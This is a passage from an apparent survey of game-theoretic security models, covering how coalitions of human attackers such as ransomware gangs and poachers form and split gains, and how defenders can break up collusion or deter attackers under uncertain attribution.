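Most of the models so far treat the attacker as one person or organization. But cybercrime often takes several people with different skills, such as one who writes the malware, one who can get into the victim's network and one who launders the money. Whether a defender needs a different kind of model for such a group depends on how closely its members work together.

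### When a group counts as one attacker

A group behaves like a single attacker if its members want the same thing and coordinate everything they do. In the model by Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker who strikes several targets at once could be such a group, because one planner chooses all the targets and adds up the gains.

Members of a coalition can want different things and still act as one if they can pay each other. Suppose two intruders can either sell stolen data, which earns the first 6 and the second 2, or demand a ransom, which earns the first 1 and the second 9. The first prefers the sale, but the ransom brings in 10 in total and the sale only 8. If the second pays the first 6 out of the ransom, they end up with 7 and 3, and both prefer the ransom. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, rely on such payments when they treat a coalition as one player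 in a model of people who jointly hold a decryption key and could sell it.

Hausken (2017), in *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers*, accepts a looser standard, treating the group as approximately one player if its members' preferences are similar enough. This approximation fails for an employee who sells a password and doesn't care what the buyer does with it, or for criminals who swap tools but attack different companies.

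Sometimes coordination makes no difference. In *Connected Subgraph Defense Games* (2019), a defender protects a connected part of a network and each attacker picks one point to attack. An attacker's success depends only on whether the defender covers that point, so every attacker picks one of the least protected points, with or without a coordinator. The defender can therefore use the same plan however many attackers there are.

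### Teams that cannot talk during the attack

Attackers who share a goal may be unable to talk once the attack begins, perhaps because their messages would give them away. Suppose there are two servers, A and B, and a guard who can protect only one of them. Two attackers can bring down a server only by hitting it together. They gain 1 if they both hit the unguarded server and nothing otherwise.

If the guard stands at A and both attackers go to A, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither attacker gains by going to B alone and the guard has no reason to move. Yet the attackers would succeed if they both switched to B. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) argues that Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to teams because it considers only changes that one player makes alone.

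Researchers instead ask how much a team can guarantee itself, which depends on when its members can communicate.

| What the attackers can do | Chance of success they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Agree on the odds, but toss separate coins | 1/4 |
| Toss one coin together before the attack | 1/2 |
| Hear from a lookout who sees the guard | 1 |

With separate coins, the attackers pick the same server only half the time, and the guard is at that server half of those times, so they succeed a quarter of the time. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) studies this case, in which teammates choose their strategies jointly but cannot synchronize their actions. A shared coin toss doubles their chance of success to one half. The lookout comes from *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017), which points out that a spy who only observes does not help a team that cannot communicate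 during play. Without that communication, the team here would still succeed only half the time.

If team members have the same payoffs and can coordinate their random choices, a modeller can again treat the team as a single player. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) studies teams whose members have different payoffs, so this simplification does not apply.

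### Dividing the gains

Treating a group as one attacker leaves out why its members joined and what each gets. Cooperative game theory starts from the value *v*(*S*), the most that a coalition *S* can obtain. Iqbal and colleagues define *v*(*S*) more cautiously, as the payoff that *S* can guarantee itself even if everyone outside it forms an opposing coalition.

A game is superadditive if two separate groups never lose by merging:

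v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any groups *S* and *T* with no member in common.

Suppose A writes an exploit, B has access to a company's network, and C can launder the proceeds. A and B can earn 60 without C by selling what they steal at a low price. All three together can earn 100. Every other group, including each person alone, earns nothing. This game is superadditive, so the three can earn the most by working together, but they still have to agree how to divide the 100.

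For a division to be in the core, the payments x(i) to the members must add up to the value of the whole group, and no subgroup may do better by leaving. Every coalition *S* must therefore satisfy

Σ x(i) ≥ v(S), where the sum runs over the members of *S*.

A and B can earn 60 by themselves, so in the core they must get at least 60 between them, and C can get at most 40. The core puts few other limits on the division. It even allows A to take all 100, because B and C earn nothing without A.

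The Shapley value gives a single way to divide the group's gains. Each member's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
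| **Average** | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

For *n* players, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* that don't include *i*, and *s* is the number of members in *S*. The Shapley division here is in the core, because A and B get 86.7 between them.

C's position is much weaker if another launderer, D, can do the same job. A and B then need only one launderer to earn 100, so neither launderer gets anything in the core. The Shapley value still gives each launderer 3.3, because each adds 40 in 2 of the 24 possible orders. That division is outside the core because A, B and C together get 96.7 but could share 100 without D.

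Some games have no core. If any two of three hackers could earn 80 together and all three could earn 100, each pair would need at least 80 to stay. The three payments would then have to total at least 120. Only 100 is available, so some pair would always do better by leaving.

### What ransomware gangs actually pay

Ransomware groups provide some evidence of how criminals divide their gains. The core operators typically supply the software, and affiliates use it to attack victims. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) traced ransom payments and found that affiliates of LockBit and DarkSide typically kept over 80%. Conti and Netwalker split payments less consistently, and their operators often seemed to get a larger share than those of LockBit and DarkSide. On average, affiliates kept a higher percentage of larger payments. *Money Over Morals* (2023) cites earlier work that also found DarkSide's split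 varied with the size of the ransom.

If one operator and one affiliate each earned nothing without the other, the Shapley value would give each half of the gains. But if the affiliate can choose between two equally good operators, the Shapley value gives the affiliate two thirds, and the core gives the affiliate everything. Competition between operators could explain why affiliates keep so much, and why operators offer better terms to those who can break into richer victims. Affiliates may also keep more because they do more of the work or take more of the risk. The payment records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because they don't show what either side could have earned with someone else.

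The theory also assumes that members keep their agreements, but A and B can't sue a launderer who disappears with the money. *Bet and Attack* (2020) proposes a technical substitute for legal enforcement when attackers jointly flood a target with traffic. Each attacker places a bet, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) automatically pays out according to the bets and each attacker's contribution. The attackers don't have to trust anyone to hold the money, but the contract still has to measure their contributions.

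### Friction between hackers

In a superadditive game, adding a member never reduces what the group can earn, so nothing stops everyone from joining one gang. One model explains why hackers don't do this by assuming friction, a loss of efficiency when they work together, since they may quarrel, distrust one another or compete for the same victims. The model assumes that friction is worst between highly skilled hackers and that members divide the proceeds equally.

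Each member's payoff is

the sum of all members' efficiencies − the sum of the losses between all pairs of members.

The group's total is this amount times the number of members, so without friction a larger group would always be better for everyone. In the model's example, a skilled hacker has an efficiency of 1 and a less skilled one 0.5. The losses are 0.3 for two skilled hackers, 0.075 for two less skilled ones and 0.1 for a mixed pair.

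| Members | Payoff for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 skilled | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 skilled | 2.20 | 8.80 |
| 3 skilled, 3 less skilled | 2.48 | 14.85 |
| 3 skilled, 4 less skilled | 2.45 | 17.15 |
| 2 skilled, 7 less skilled | 2.23 | 20.03 |

Members each earn the most in a group of six, although a group of nine earns more in total. Group size is limited because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the membership, while the sum of efficiencies grows only in proportion to it. In simulations with many skill levels, higher friction generally led to smaller groups with more similar members.

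The hackers who can form the best group do so, those left over form the best group they can, and so on. This arrangement is in the core, because no set of hackers could all do better by forming a new group. But it isn't always Nash stable, because a hacker may want to move to another existing group. For example, with three skilled hackers and four less skilled ones, six form a group and get 2.48 each, while the seventh works alone and gets 0.5. The seventh would like to join and get 2.45, but the others refuse because each of them would also drop to 2.45.

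That refusal depends on the rule of equal shares. The seventh hacker would raise the group's total by 2.30 and should accept 1, which would leave the other six with 16.15 to share, or 2.69 each. A gang that can hire helpers for a fee can therefore grow larger than the model predicts. The uneven splits in ransomware suggest that criminals do not insist on equal shares.

Researchers tested the friction model on 4,242 posts that 794 people wrote on Hackhound, a hacker forum, between 2012 and 2015. Removing everyone who had posted only once left 370 people. The researchers measured each hacker's efficiency by their number of posts, linked everyone who replied to a post with the person who started the discussion, and divided the resulting network into 32 clusters. In the largest cluster, the number of hackers fell as efficiency rose, as the model predicts. One other cluster did not follow this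 pattern.

This is weak evidence about attacks. Someone who posts often may be skilled, but may also be a beginner with many questions. Replying to a post is not the same as breaking into a network together, and the data don't record any attacks. On almost any forum, a few people post a lot and most post little, so a gardening forum would probably show the same pattern. The researchers also estimated the amount of friction from the groups they observed, so the model's close fit to those groups is not independent support for it.

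### Sharing information with a rival

Hackers can also help each other without forming a group. They may exchange what they know about a company's weaknesses and then compete to exploit them. *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Hackers*, also by Hausken, models two hackers and one firm. Each hacker chooses an attack effort *T* and an amount of information *S* to share, while the firm chooses its defence. The strength of hacker *i*'s attack is

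T(i) + γS(j) + (λ/2)S(i)S(j),

where *γ* is how useful the other hacker's information is and *λ* is how much they learn by combining what they know. Each hacker wins a share of the firm's asset equal to that hacker's strength divided by the sum of both hackers' strengths and the firm's defence. Effort is costly, but sharing costs nothing directly. Its drawback is that it strengthens a rival.

If the asset is worth 10, a unit of attack costs 1, a unit of defence costs 0.5 and *λ* is 0.5, Hausken's solution gives these results.

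| Usefulness of shared information (γ) | Information each hacker shares | Attack effort of each | Profit of each | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 60% |

As information becomes more useful, the hackers share more and attack less, but the total strength of the attack stays the same. The firm therefore loses no more than before, though the hackers keep more profit. Hausken concludes that firms may have less to fear from hackers' sharing than they think. The hackers also share more when defence becomes more expensive for the firm. Once *γ* passes about 0.95, they stop attacking because information alone gives them all the strength they need. Each then relies on the other's information, and sharing declines.

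These figures are not a Nash equilibrium, because a hacker can gain by changing effort and sharing together, though not by making a small change to either one alone. In the middle row, a hacker who stopped sharing and raised their effort from 1.16 to 1.43 would increase their profit from 0.844 to 0.854. A hacker who stopped attacking and gave away 10 units of information would make much more, 1.37, because the model puts no limit on sharing and rewards both hackers for combining what they know. The reassuring conclusion for firms therefore depends on behaviour that neither hacker would stick to.

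Hausken's 2017 model avoids this problem by having the hackers act in turn. Two firms set their defences, then one hacker attacks them and passes information to a second. The firms then exchange information and renew their defences before the second hacker attacks. The hackers want money, a reputation for skill, and useful information in return for what they share.

In this model, when attacking becomes expensive relative to what the firms' assets are worth to the first hacker, that hacker attacks less but shares a larger fraction of what the attack uncovers. A weaker attack uncovers less, and according to the model's formulas, if the effort halves, the fraction shared doubles, so the other hacker receives the same amount of useful information as before. This can continue only until the first hacker is sharing everything.

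The first hacker shares less with a partner for whom attacking is expensive, although that partner needs the help most. Such a partner makes poor use of the information and has less to offer in return. If the firms' defences deter the partner from attacking at all, the first hacker shares nothing. A hacker who wants a reputation shares more. Hausken cites conflicting accounts of whether real hackers prefer to guard their secrets or show off what they know.

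### Letting others take the risk

An attacker may also benefit from a joint attack without taking part. *Towards an Iterated Game Model with Multiple Adversaries in Smart-World Systems* (2018), by He and colleagues, adapts the public goods game, which economists use to study who pays for things that everyone can enjoy. Each of *N* attackers has one unit of resources and either puts it into the attack or keeps it. The attack multiplies the resources by *r*, and all *N* attackers share the proceeds equally, including those who stood aside. If *m* attackers take part, someone who joins gets

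rm/N − β(1 − p^m),

where *p* is the chance that one participant escapes detection and *β* is the penalty. Someone who stands aside gets rm/N + 1.

The simulations by He and colleagues use three attackers, with *r* at 1.6 and *p* at 0.9. Without a penalty, each attacker gets 1.6 if all three join and 1 if nobody does. But joining adds only 1.6/3 = 0.53 to an attacker's own proceeds and uses up a unit worth 1, so each does better by leaving the attack to the others. This is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation to stay out grows with group size, because each participant gets back a smaller fraction of what they put in.

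Attackers who meet repeatedly can overcome the temptation not to cooperate by basing each choice on what happened in the previous round. In the simulations, attackers who tried to maximize one another's payoffs ended up joining forces every time. Others used an extortion strategy, which keeps the gains of the player using it at a fixed multiple of everyone else's. Penalties lowered the payoffs and allowed harsher extortion, which made it harder for the attackers to cooperate.

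The assumption that bystanders get an equal share suits attackers who all want a power company to fail, but not a ransomware gang, which can refuse to pay anyone who didn't help. If only participants shared the proceeds, nobody could profit by standing aside. But with a penalty of 1, a lone attacker would then get 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5, while each member of a group of three would get 1.6 − 0.271 = 1.33. Attackers would have no reason to team up unless they could earn more together than separately, as A, B and C do.

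### Splitting the prize, the risk and the cost

In some systems no single attacker can succeed. Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEE-BFT*, consider a secret spread across the computers of several cloud providers, at least *K* of which must collude to steal it. They divide a prize *ω* equally if they escape detection. If each member independently has a probability *q* of exposing the scheme, and each pays a sanction *F* when that happens, collusion is worthwhile only if

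(1 − q)^K × ω/K ≥ (1 − (1 − q)^K) × F.

With a prize of 100, a sanction of 10 and a 5% chance of exposure per member, three colluders expect about 27 each. Eleven expect less than 1 each, and twelve expect a loss. The group never wants more than *K* members, because each extra member takes a share and adds to the risk of exposure. Shamis and colleagues find that even when collusion would be profitable, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody joins, since a provider who approaches the others and fails may get caught without gaining anything.

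Members can also share the cost of an attack. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) studies services that publish random numbers, which blockchains use for tasks such as choosing who approves transactions. Each number takes a fixed time to compute so that nobody learns it early, but an attacker with faster hardware can finish first. If the hardware is three times as fast and costs $0.05 a second, an attack on a beacon with a delay of *T* seconds costs 0.05T/3 dollars. A $10 prize is therefore not worth pursuing once the delay reaches 600 seconds.

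Sharing costs does not by itself change the delay that the beacon needs. Shang and Chen argue that a coalition of ten would require a delay ten times as long, because each member pays only a tenth of the cost, but they compare one member's share of the cost with the whole coalition's prize. At a delay of 600 seconds, each of the ten members pays $1 and receives $1, so the coalition breaks even, as a lone attacker does.

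A coalition can still help the attackers in other ways. With a delay of 300 seconds, an attack costs $5. Ten rivals racing for the same $10 prize would spend $50 between them, while a coalition of ten would spend $5 and make each member a profit of 50 cents. A coalition might also afford faster hardware than any member could alone, which would require a longer delay.

### What limits the size of a group

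The models give different reasons for a group to stop growing.

| Model | Reason to work together | What limits the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit, access and laundering** | Each member has a skill the others lack | Nothing, if members divide the gains acceptably |
| **Friction** | Larger groups earn more per member | Losses between pairs, and equal sharing |
| **Information sharing** | Others know useful things | Rivalry, and partners too weak to be worth helping |
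| **Public goods** | Resources earn more in an attack | Free riding, and a risk of detection that grows with each participant |
| **Collusion between providers** | Fewer than *K* members get nothing | A smaller share and a higher risk for each extra member |
| **Randomness beacon** | Members share the cost | Nothing, in the model as Shang and Chen state it |

Hausken's models always have two hackers, so they can show when one stops helping the other but not how large a group would become. The two models with detection assume that every participant adds the same independent risk. This is plausible for providers who must each tamper with their own machines, but less so for a gang, where an informer who knows everyone is far more dangerous than a launderer who has met only one member.

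Galinkin argues that coalitions should be a common consideration in security, since there are many independent groups of attackers, and many groups within a company that may have their own defence strategies. The models in this section mostly reduce the defender to a fixed chance of detection or a penalty. Coalitional and collusive security games instead include a defender who chooses a strategy with the attackers' alliances in mind.

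## How can a defender break up or deter a group of attackers?

Suppose A writes the exploit, B gets into the network and C launders the money. They earn 100 together but nothing alone. If the defender can keep them from working together, it doesn't need to guard their target. If it can't, it may still be able to make the partnership unattractive to one of them, or punish an attack afterwards.

### Cutting the links between attackers

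*Coalitional Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) models a defender who breaks up a network of terrorists. Each attacker has certain skills and can use each skill in a limited number of attacks. Each type of target has a value and requires a particular set of skills to attack. Attackers can pool their skills in a coalition only if a chain of links within the coalition connects them. A coalition's value is the total value of the best set of attacks it has the skills to carry out.

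In these terms, an attack that needs only an exploit and access is worth 60, and one that also needs laundering is worth 100. If each of the three can join only one attack, they choose the one worth 100. If A and B could each join two attacks but C still only one, they would carry out one of each kind and earn 160.

The defender has to predict which coalitions will form. Guo and colleagues assume that only stable coalitions will, but they can't define stability with the core, because the core is empty in some games. They use the least core instead, which contains the ways of dividing the earnings that minimize the most any group could gain by leaving. In the earlier example, where any two of three hackers could earn 80 and all three could earn 100, equal shares give each pair a total of 66.7, so a pair could gain 13.3 by leaving. Any other division would let some pair gain more.

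By this standard, merging every connected group into one coalition is always stable. Two groups that merge can still carry out both of their old plans, so together they earn at least as much as before. If they share any extra equally, nobody gets less and no subgroup has more reason to leave. The defender can therefore predict the coalitions from the network alone, without knowing how the members divide the money. Merging also gives the attackers their highest possible total earnings, so the prediction is cautious.

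The defender can cut any link at a cost, and its total loss is

Σ v(S) + Σ λ(i, j),

where the first sum runs over the connected groups that remain and the second over the links the defender cuts, with λ(i, j) the cost of cutting the link between *i* and *j*. Suppose A knows B and B knows C, but A and C have no link. Cutting A–B costs 70 and cutting B–C costs 20.

| Links cut | Groups that remain | Attackers' gains | Cost of cutting | Total loss |
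|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B–C | A and B; C | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A–B | A; B and C | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Both | A; B; C | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The defender should cut the expensive link and leave the cheap one intact, unless cutting A–B costs more than 80. In that case, it is better to remove the launderer and accept the smaller attack.

### Choosing the cuts

A defender deciding which links to cut in a network of 30 has more than a billion combinations to choose from. Guo and colleagues prove that the defender's problem is MAX SNP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a loss arbitrarily close to the minimum. The proof shows that a method for solving this problem could also solve a known hard problem, separating three given points in a network by cutting links with the smallest total weight. Even working out the best attacks for a single coalition is NP-hard.

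Their program adds possible coalitions as it needs them, just as other programs add patrols or sensor layouts. To save time, it values each coalition as if the members could carry out fractions of an attack. This can overstate the value by a factor of at most one plus the number of skills, and the defender's loss is at most that factor times the minimum possible loss. The default tests use 20 skills, so the guarantee is weak: the loss could be up to 21 times the minimum.

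The program did far better than that in tests on artificial networks with randomly chosen skills, target values and cutting costs. The more careful version came close to the best possible plan, even when the attackers valued targets up to 30% more or less than the defender thought. An exact method that lists every coalition could not handle 60 attackers. Guo and colleagues judged that their program could easily handle a real network of 76 Middle Eastern terrorist groups with an average of 3.4 links each.

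These tests varied the defender's estimates of target values but assumed it knew the network. Mistakes about the network can be worse. Suppose A and C also know each other and the defender hasn't noticed. Cutting A–B then leaves all three connected through C, so the defender spends 70 and still loses 100 to the attack. It would have done better to do nothing. If it had known about the A–C link and could cut it for 20, it could have isolated A for a total of 90. Investigators rarely have a full map of a criminal network. The model also assumes that attackers can't make new links after the cuts.

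The model also leaves out friction within a gang, which could keep the gang small even if its members know many people. A defender who ignores this friction may waste effort cutting links that nobody would have used.

In practice, cutting a link could mean freezing a bank account, closing a front company or blocking a road. Guo and colleagues cite an FBI official's 2003 testimony to Congress that investigating the finances of terrorist supporters in the United States had helped prevent four attacks abroad. This is some evidence that cutting off money helps prevent attacks, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate which links to cut.

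### Protecting two partners' targets unequally

A defender can also leave the link between attackers in place and give one of them a reason not to use it. *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) studies two attackers, each with their own set of targets. Both see the defender's coverage, and each then picks a target and decides whether to offer to collude. If both offer, they receive a bonus for every successful attack and split everything equally. The defender loses whatever the attackers gain, including the bonus.

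The bonus stands for whatever the attackers save or earn by cooperating. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* gives the example of poachers who share storage and transport. Another example is American payday lenders, who partnered with Native American tribes because state regulations don't apply to the tribes.

Suppose two attackers each have one target worth 10, and a single guard splits time between the two targets. Attacking a guarded target yields nothing, and colluding adds 2 to the payoff from each successful attack.

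| Guard's time at each target | Attackers' gains alone | Gains if they collude | Result | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 5 and 5 | 6 each | They collude | 12 |
| 39%, 61% | 6.1 and 3.9 | 6 each | The first refuses | 10 |

Moving the guard makes the first attacker slightly better off alone than colluding with the second. The second attacker would still like to collude but can't without the first.

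In general, let the better-placed attacker expect *h* alone and the other *l*, and let the bonus be *ε*. If they collude, each gets at most

(h + l + 2ε)/2,

because there are two attacks and at most one bonus for each. The better-placed attacker prefers to work alone if *h* is larger than this, which means h − l > 2ε. A gap of twice the bonus is therefore always enough to end collusion between rational attackers, if the better-placed one breaks a tie in the defender's favour. A smaller gap usually works, because a guard may stop an attack and with it the bonus. In the example, the attackers can expect only one bonus between them, so a gap of 2 is enough rather than 4.

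Unequal protection doesn't add to the defender's losses in this example, because one attacker gains what the other loses. When each attacker can choose among several targets, unequal protection can raise the attackers' combined gains, so the defender shouldn't make the gap in protection larger than necessary.

The argument depends on the attackers splitting their gains equally. The two can still earn 12 together, compared with a total of 10 apart. If they agreed to divide the 12 into 7 and 5, both would do better than alone, and the defender's unequal coverage would have achieved nothing. Gholami and colleagues justify equal shares with evidence that people dislike unequal outcomes, and their method can handle other fixed splits. But a gang that bargains over each job can get around the defence, and ransomware groups already divide their gains unequally.

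### Poachers on Mechanical Turk

Gholami (2019), in *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, describes in full how people behaved in this game. About 700 people played it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played a poacher who could set a snare in one of nine squares on one side of a park, while a partner hunted on the other side. Players could see how many hippos were in each square and how likely they were to meet a ranger there. They gained the value of the animals if they succeeded and lost 1 if a ranger caught them, and colluding added 1 to each success. Each player earned 50 cents plus a bonus of 4 cents to $1.32, depending on the result.

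The game led players to think their partner was another person, but the partner was a computer program that offered to collude only when it had the worse side of the park. About 50 new people played each version, so nobody could use what they had learned in another version.

With a bonus of 1, a gap of 2 should always be enough to end collusion between rational poachers. For the two maps in the experiment, Gholami and colleagues calculated that this collusion would end abruptly at gaps of 0.9 and 0.8, and that the defender's loss would be lowest at 1.5. They tested gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

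The share of better-placed players who offered to collude fell gradually as the gap grew. Many of them refused when the gap was small, even though colluding would have paid, and many offered when it was large, even though colluding would cost them money. Players on the worse side were very willing to collude at every gap, as the theory predicts, since they had the most to gain.

Some better-placed players gave up money to share with a partner, perhaps because they disliked unequal outcomes. Personal attitudes probably mattered too, since players who put the group before the individual in a questionnaire were more willing to collude in almost every version of the game.

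Gholami then used a version of quantal response to estimate from these choices how likely each kind of player was to collude and to attack each square. On both maps, coverage designed around these estimates led to lower losses than any of the four versions designed for rational poachers. The difference was statistically significant in six of the eight comparisons. It is less clear how well the estimates would apply to other situations, because the new players faced the same maps and rules as the players whose choices had produced the estimates.

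The defender sometimes lost more when players colluded less. On the second map, players colluded less often at a gap of 3 than at a gap of 2, but the defender lost more. To widen the gap, the defender had to leave one side of the park more exposed, and some players colluded anyway.

*Imbalanced Collusive Security Games* (Ou, Tambe and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study with 1,800 people, included attackers whose targets initially differed in value. If the attackers are modelled as rational, the recommended strategy is always to break up their partnership. If the model allows for human error, this is recommended only when the attackers' rewards are unequal. When the rewards are equal, the second model predicts that collusion will be hard to stop, so the recommended strategy is to focus on limiting the damage.

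In all these experiments, players could not talk to their partner, negotiate over shares or meet the same partner again. Real poachers can do all three, so they would probably be harder to separate. To separate them, a defender also has to know what each attacker can gain alone, how much they gain by cooperating and how they divide it. In the example with one guard, if the bonus were 3 instead of 2, each attacker would earn 6.5 by colluding, and the first would agree to collude.

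### Independent attackers of unequal strength

Attackers who never cooperate can still affect one another. Xu and Zhuang (2019), in *A Study on a Sequential One‐Defender‐N‐Attacker Game*, point out that models often merge all of a government's enemies into one, which can lead to poor investments if those enemies want very different things. Merging them also leaves out the possibility that two independent attackers may drive each other away.

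Hausken and Bier (2011), in *Defending against multiple different attackers*, model one defender and several attackers who compete for the same asset. In a simple version, all players choose their effort at the same time, value the asset equally and receive a share of it equal to their share of the total effort. A strong attacker has a low cost per unit of effort. With two attackers, the weaker one stays out if its unit cost is at least the sum of the defender's and the strong attacker's unit costs.

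| Cost of a unit of effort to defender, strong attacker, weak attacker | Share of the asset for each |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1.5 | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 33%, 67%, 0% |

In the second row, the strong attacker takes so much that the weak one gives up. Hausken and Bier find that the defender then concentrates entirely on the strong attacker. The defender faces one fewer opponent than in the first row but keeps less of the asset. If the strong attacker were arrested, the weak one would return, and the defender would keep 60%.

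A defender with a cost advantage may be able to deter attacks by moving first. Suppose an asset is worth 10, and a unit of effort costs the defender 1 and the attacker 4. Once the defender has put in 10/4 = 2.5 units, any attack costs the attacker more than it gains. The defender keeps the whole asset and nets 7.5, compared with 6.4 if both sides move at once. The same defence deters any weaker attacker who values the asset equally, so the defender needs to plan only for the strongest.

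A defender cannot deter an attacker that moves first. Hausken and Bier take this as a reason to defend in advance rather than react, but deterring an attack is not always better for the defender than suffering one. In this example, an attacker that moves first makes only a small effort, and the defender responds, keeps 87.5% of the asset and has about 7.7 left, slightly more than with deterrence. The stronger argument for defending in advance is that a company often discovers an intrusion only after the data has gone. In either case, the defender has to know each attacker's cost of effort and how much each one values the asset.

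### When the defender isn't sure whom to blame

A strong attacker can drive others out, but an aggressive one can also encourage them by drawing suspicion away from them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a defender who threatens retaliation to deter attacks but can't always tell who attacked. At most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to attack. The defender sees evidence that may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong attacker, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

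Retaliating against a guilty attacker is worth *y* to the defender, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If retaliation costs an attacker 1, attacker *i* attacks when the gain *x*(*i*) is greater than

Σ [π(i, s) − π(0, s)] r(i, s),

where the sum runs over the kinds of evidence *s*. Here π(i, s) is the chance of that evidence after an attack by *i*, π(0, s) is its chance when nobody attacks, and r(i, s) is the chance that the defender then retaliates against *i*. The formula subtracts π(0, s) because an attacker who does nothing may suffer retaliation anyway.

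Suppose there are two possible attackers, X and Y. After any attack, the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure. If X and Y attack equally often, evidence against Y is right 80% of the time, so Y faces retaliation for 80% of its attacks. If X starts to attack twice as often as Y, the probability that evidence against Y is right falls to

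0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 67%.

The defender no longer retaliates against Y, although Y has done nothing different and the investigators are just as competent as before. Y can now attack without fear of retaliation. X's aggression protects Y, even though the two have no agreement and may be enemies.

Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker attacks relative to the other. If X and Y both double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before, so they don't keep encouraging each other until both attack at every opportunity. Aggressive attackers also face more retaliation, which holds them back somewhat. In equilibrium, attackers therefore differ less in how often they attack than in how much they want to.

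### Better evidence, weaker deterrence

Better detection can weaken deterrence by making it harder to tell who attacked. Suppose there are two attackers, X and Y, and the defender detects all of Y's attacks and none of X's, so it knows that every attack it detects is Y's. It then installs a system that also detects X's attacks, but these leave the same traces as Y's. If the two attack equally often, each detected attack is now only 50% likely to be Y's. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure who attacked will no longer retaliate against either of them.

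More certainty can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, the evidence is right 80% of the time and X and Y attack equally often. Of every 100 attacks by Y, 80 produce evidence against Y, and so do 20 of every 100 attacks by X. If a new forensic test proves Y's guilt in 40 of the 80 cases, the other 40 still look just like the 20 attacks by X, so the chance that Y is guilty in any of these 60 cases is 40/60, or 67%. That is too low for the defender to retaliate, so Y's risk of retaliation falls from 80% to 40%.

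Baliga and colleagues also identify three improvements that never weaken deterrence. The defender can reduce false alarms, detect more attacks whose source is clear, or miss an attack altogether instead of blaming the wrong attacker. The third helps because wrong accusations make the defender doubt its evidence against everyone else.

A defender who can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating can deter every attacker more strongly. In the forensic example, the defender could promise to retaliate even without conclusive proof. But it shouldn't promise to retaliate more after every kind of evidence. If a system produces 90 real alarms and ten false ones a year, and deterrence reduces the real ones to ten, half of the remaining alarms are false. Harsher retaliation after an alarm would then often punish someone innocent.

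In the model, a defender always benefits from gaining a means of retaliation more destructive than any it already has. Gaining a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it where it would otherwise have struck harder. The model includes the risk that the other side strikes back only as one of the drawbacks of retaliation for the defender.

### Mistaken identity and false flags

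Defenders sometimes blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room full of servers. The attackers turned out to be two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli.

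Some attackers cause such mistakes on purpose. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a convenient choice because it was already suspected of earlier attacks. The model predicts that attackers will imitate rivals who are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. The known cases fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence because they include only the false flags that investigators saw through.

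In 2018, the US Department of Defense published a strategy that concentrated on China and Russia as its most capable opponents in cyberspace. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that this focus tempts other countries to become more aggressive. Based on their model, they suggest directing extra retaliation at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the ones who attack most. These are the attackers whose attacks are easy to attribute and who respond most to the threat of retaliation.

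To follow this advice, a defender has to know how often each suspect attacks, what traces each leaves and how each would respond to a stronger threat. Most of that knowledge comes from earlier investigations, so one wrong attribution can lead to another. For example, if nobody had found the teenagers in 1998, investigators would have suspected Iraq more strongly after the next attack.

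## What happens when several defenders each protect themselves?

Almost every model so far has a single defender who decides how to protect all the targets. In practice, thousands of companies each protect their own systems, and their choices affect one another in two opposite ways. A company that keeps an intruder out also protects the partners the intruder could have reached through its network. It pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it tends to spend too little on security. But a company that is visibly hard to attack may divert the intruder to a competitor. Companies may then spend too much, each trying to look harder to attack than the others.

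### When an attack can spread

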